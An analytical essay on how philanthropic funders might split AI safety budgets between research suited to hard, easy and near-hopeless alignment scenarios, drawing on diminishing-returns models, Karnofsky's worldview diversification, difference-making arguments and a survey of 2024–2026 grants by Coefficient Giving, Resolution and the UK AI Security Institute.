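Suppose returns are logarithmic and the field spends 500 million dollars a year on hard-world research, 450 million on easy-world research and 50 million on research for near-hopeless worlds. The next dollar does about 6.4 times as much good in hard-world research as in easy-world research, and about 4.3 times as much as in near-hopeless-world research. A foundation with 10 million dollars should therefore give it all to hard-world research, since this raises spending there by only 2 percent and hardly lowers returns. The field as a whole would still fund all three.

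If the field instead spent $930 million on research for the hard world, $50 million for the easy one and $20 million for the near-hopeless one, the next dollar would do about 2.6 times as much good in easy-world research as in hard-world research. The foundation should then give everything to the feedback team, even though its credences haven't changed. Someone who saw only its accounts might think it reckless in the first case and timid in this one.

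It's harder to say which case is closer to reality. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models' outputs, which suggests that easy-world methods already get plenty of attention. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory and related experiments, claims that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Resolution's founders have an obvious interest in saying so, but their claim is consistent with the staff numbers.

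An area can also be neglected because others looked at it and found nothing worth funding. The foundation should ask why the theory team has no other backers, and whether its grant would lead an existing backer to withdraw. If another funder would respond by moving 10 million dollars elsewhere, the foundation would in effect be paying for whatever that funder supports next.

### Doubts about the weights

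Uncertainty about a credence isn't by itself a reason to spread the money. A funder who thinks the chance of the hard world is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent has a credence of 20 percent, and the weights are already based on that figure.

Doubt about how well ordinary methods work has a much larger effect. Suppose the funder thinks these methods are as likely to succeed in 90 percent of easy worlds as in 99 percent. The weights become about 58 percent for the hard world, 41 for the easy one and 1 for the near-hopeless one. Under square-root returns, the hard world's share of the budget falls from 98 to 67 percent. Under constant returns it still gets everything, so the funder's accounts look the same whether the case for hard-world research is overwhelming or fairly close.

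Disagreement among informed people is a further reason for doubt. Karnofsky gave it considerable weight when he defended what he calls worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He noticed that some intelligent people reject each worldview even though they know the arguments for it, and he could imagine coming to agree with any of them.

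He starts with the case against his own policy. He estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent, while preventing the loss of a year of human life cost about 100 dollars. Someone who values the two years equally should consider the campaigns 10,000 times better, and someone who thinks hens have no moral importance should consider them worthless. The true value of a year of hen life is unlikely to fall in the narrow range that would make the two causes about equally good. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1 to 10 percent chance that it is right seems enough reason to spend all the money according to it.

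Karnofsky argues that an investor has a special reason to fear bankruptcy, while a foundation that achieves nothing suffers no comparable disaster, so he doesn't argue that foundations should play safe. His main reason for spreading the money is that returns diminish. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, backing the best one alone achieves 10 units of good, while an even split achieves 14. Under the power formula, a little over half the money goes to the best worldview, and the total is nearly 16.

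The three-world example gives the opposite result under the same returns. Putting everything into hard-world research achieves about 20 percent more than an even split, because there are only two alternatives and one is nearly worthless. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger when there are many decent options. He also says the argument doesn't apply if one option is better by orders of magnitude, if the funder is highly confident in one cause, or if the donor gives $100 or even $100,000 a year.

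He also argues that people with different values might agree, before knowing which of them will be rich, that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others will support everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. That is a good reason for a large foundation to fund both vitamins and alignment. But it has little bearing on the choice between the theory team and the feedback team, who want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree mainly about facts.

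How people respond to disagreement can also show that they have stopped weighing probabilities. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who is pretty sure that alignment will be solved by default. When he tells people this, they ask whether he is more than 99 percent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 percent. The post grants that 1 percent of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important, and should give alignment by default a substantial probability when they spread their bets. Karnofsky similarly criticizes people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99 percent likely to be wrong. He thinks they leave themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds.

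### Learning before committing

A funder who expects to learn something can do better by spending in stages. Suppose the theory team's approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and each million dollars for the team does 5 units of good if it is and none if it isn't. Each million for the feedback team does 2 units either way. Giving the theory team 10 million dollars at once is worth 25 units on average. But if 2 million is enough to find out whether the approach is sound, the foundation can start with that and then give the other 8 million to whichever team looks better, which is worth 33 units on average.

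The gain depends on having a real test, and on the feedback team still being there if the theory fails. Similarly, Karnofsky argues that a foundation that keeps staff and contacts in several cause areas can increase its spending quickly if its best guess changes.

Small early grants can also lead to successes that nobody predicted. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS, which was then a side project for some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. But Coefficient tells this story in a letter that is partly about its own achievements, and doesn't say how many equally small grants failed.

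Karnofsky adds that a funder with ten very different long shots can learn from its own record, because ten failures would suggest that it was doing something wrong. This works if each has a 10 percent chance, since at least one of ten independent attempts would then succeed about 65 percent of the time. It doesn't work for attempts as unlikely to succeed as the theory grant, because all ten would almost certainly fail however good the funder's judgement was.

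Funding several approaches can be useful even when they are all meant for hard worlds. Resolution expects partial success in one area to fill gaps left by another. For instance, a theory of how neural networks learn might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, might supply that aim. A funder could follow this advice by spreading money across five kinds of theory while giving nothing to easy-world research.

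### Hard-world policies in an easy world

A policy designed for hard worlds can do more damage than a theory that nobody needs, which does little harm beyond wasting money. In the comments on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, the post's writer worries that people who focus on worlds in which advanced AI comes soon, improves suddenly and isn't aligned by default may be drawn to costly and uncooperative plans, such as relying on a single safe AI project to win the race. The writer's intuition is that if any one of those three assumptions is false, the best plans tend to be more collaborative and to do less damage if they fail.

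Suppose such a policy raises the chance of success in the hard world by one percentage point and lowers it in the easy world by 0.3 points. For the funder with credences of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the overall change is 0.2 × 0.01 − 0.7 × 0.003, or −0.0001, so the policy does slightly more harm than good. It would break even if it lowered the chance of success in the easy world by a little under 0.29 points. Because the easy world is three and a half times as likely as the hard one, a small side effect there can cancel a larger benefit in the hard world.

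The funder should leave out a policy that is harmful in easy worlds, or change it until it no longer is. Diversification is the wrong remedy because giving half the money to a harmful policy still does half the harm.

### Wanting one's own grant to matter

Some funders might spread their money to be sure that it does some good, but this can lower the chance of preventing a catastrophe. In the two-world example with a 10 percent credence in the hard world, the theory grant had a 10 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and the feedback grant a 3.6 in a million chance. If the foundation gives each team half the money, some of it goes to research suited to the real world, whichever world that is. But at constant returns, the chance of preventing a catastrophe is then 6.8 in a million, down from 10 in a million if the theory team gets it all.

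Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that true benevolence is most fundamentally a desire for the world to be better. People often describe it as a desire to make a difference, but the two desires can lead to different choices. In particular, someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make can violate stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly everyone in the debate about fanaticism accepts.

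For example, suppose a hundred people are stranded on one of two islands, each equally likely, and the only rescue boat is on its way to one of them. A donor can save one person elsewhere for certain, so that 1 or 101 people are rescued in all. Or the donor can pay for the boat to go to the other island and save two people elsewhere, so that 2 or 102 are rescued. The odds are even either way, so the second option is better for the people as a group. But compared with doing nothing, it either saves 102 more lives or loses 98, and a donor who dislikes risk in the difference they make may therefore choose the first. Someone might also object to taking the boat away from people it would have reached, but that is a separate worry about doing harm.

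Greaves and colleagues also argue that such preferences lead to a strong form of collective defeat, in which everyone's caution makes the overall result worse. Suppose 100 donors each hold one ticket. Exactly one ticket will save 1,000 people, but nobody knows which, and any donor can swap their ticket for the certainty of saving five. If all of them swap, they save 500 people in total, whereas if none do, they are certain to save 1,000, although 99 of them will have saved no one. The case for funding many speculative research programmes is similar if at least one is likely to work, but much weaker if they would probably all fail together.

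In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Greaves applied the idea to extinction. Someone who wants to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk, because their contribution has only a minuscule chance of preventing extinction. She pointed out that people normally mean something else by risk aversion. Someone averse to bad outcomes for the world might be especially keen to prevent extinction.

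This partly answers funders who reject Tarsney's argument about uncertainty over the rest of the universe because they care only about what their own money achieves. They can hold that view, but they can't defend it as pure concern for other people. *Better difference-making views* proposes revisions to such preferences that avoid some of the objections. But some of these revisions could support risky bets even more strongly than expected value does, so they wouldn't necessarily help a funder who wanted a reason for caution.

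### When thin funding achieves nothing

In all the curves behind the table, the first dollar spent in an area is assumed to do the most good, but that isn't true of many projects. If each of three approaches needs 8 million dollars before it produces anything, a funder with 10 million gets a result by funding one of them and nothing by dividing the money equally among all three. Spreading the money still works if other funders will provide the rest, which is one more reason to ask about their plans.

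Resolution applies this argument to alignment theory. It thinks that the engineering needed to automate research is hard for small nonprofits, and that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with organisations that can't afford strong security. A single large organisation can pay for security once and use it for many lines of research. Separate groups may also exchange ideas too slowly. If they do so every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only about six exchanges. Resolution wants its researchers in close contact and aims for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

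Resolution's founders made this argument while raising money for such an organisation, but they also acknowledge that it may compete with other groups for scarce experienced researchers and reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. Resolution plans to give several research directors substantial autonomy so that its research doesn't become uniform. It describes its work as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". A funder can therefore concentrate its money on one organisation and still support many ideas.

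The staff time that grants require can also be a reason to concentrate funding. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants required its staff to recruit a founder or effectively build an organisation first. Comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each area can miss such opportunities, because there is nothing to fund until someone has done that work. In its letter, Coefficient Giving proposes paying more attention to such ambitious goals and less to marginal comparisons.

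The point at which extra money stops helping can also change. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk, and that much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Ten years later, his former organisation expects to commit more than a billion dollars in a year.

### What large funders do

That figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. The portion for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

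In its letter, Coefficient calls its approach diversified. It has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". One team plans for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different timelines.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, covered in July by Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), nevertheless funds research well suited to hard worlds. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, aims to make progress on alignment that people can be more confident in, or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard. This work is also useful outside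 hard worlds, since Resolution expects that a better understanding of how models learn will improve current training methods.

Coefficient also approved 10 million dollars to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together with the full Resolution grant, that is about 17 percent of a billion-dollar year. Coefficient's staff recommended more than 70 million dollars over two years for Redwood Research, which Shlegeris runs and which is known for work on AI control, meaning ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Including Redwood raises the share to about 24 percent. Without Redwood, and with only Resolution's base amount, the share is about 12 percent.

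These percentages cover only the grants that Coefficient's post names. About 700 million dollars of the year's expected total is for other work, some of which could also depend on hard worlds. A further 68 million dollars went to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is useful in any world. The known share is far below the 86 to 98 percent in the table, but that doesn't show Coefficient rejects the leverage argument. Much of its spending trains people or builds organisations that could work on either kind of problem, and it may think ordinary methods fail in easy worlds more than 1 percent of the time.

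### A government fund and the smaller funders

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with governments, companies and charities from several countries. In February 2026, its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 27 million pounds for 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications. The average grant is about 450,000 pounds, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range from 50,000 to a million. The whole fund is worth about 36 million dollars, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

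The Institute's main reason is that methods that work for today's models may fail as systems become more capable, which is the possibility that defines a hard world. It spreads the money because it thinks progress needs many disciplines. OpenAI contributed 5.6 million pounds. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* likewise favours conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

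The value of a large part of this fund plausibly depends on alignment being hard. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first is meant for cases where alignment may have failed. UK AISI also quotes a supporter who describes the project as seeking provable guarantees of alignment.

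But the Institute's published examples are mixed. One team is building Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design, partly as groundwork for aligning superintelligence. Another, at Stanford, wants to make the results of training runs easier to predict, which could also help developers in an easy world. A third applies the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems. Without a description of all 60 projects, any exact percentage would be a guess.

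The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the project later said on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. This shows a practical weakness in relying on other funders to keep money spread across the field. A foundation that didn't fund theory because the Institute already did would have had to reconsider within months.

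*AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders and doesn't describe any of them as dedicated to alignment theory. Its rough estimates of their giving in 2026 add up to about 1.8 billion dollars, more than half of it from Coefficient, though some of the money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about 35 million dollars in 2025, mostly to reduce extreme risks from AI. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) draws on two of the fund's grant rounds for a list of charities that includes a category for mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. But the fund isn't dedicated to theory either, since Tallinn's stated priorities also include limits on AI development and legal liability for AI companies.

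Resolution may become the closest thing to such a fund. Its grant includes a budget for good alignment research elsewhere and for the shared services that researchers depend on. Resolution calls this budget small but doesn't state its size. Kidd's grant to PIBBSS also supported basic research, but it was a single donation rather than a fund.

None of these funders has announced a policy of concentrating on hard worlds. The larger ones describe their giving as a spread of bets, and the grants best suited to hard worlds are parts of broader portfolios. Objections to total concentration therefore apply to a policy that someone could adopt but that none of these funders claims to follow.
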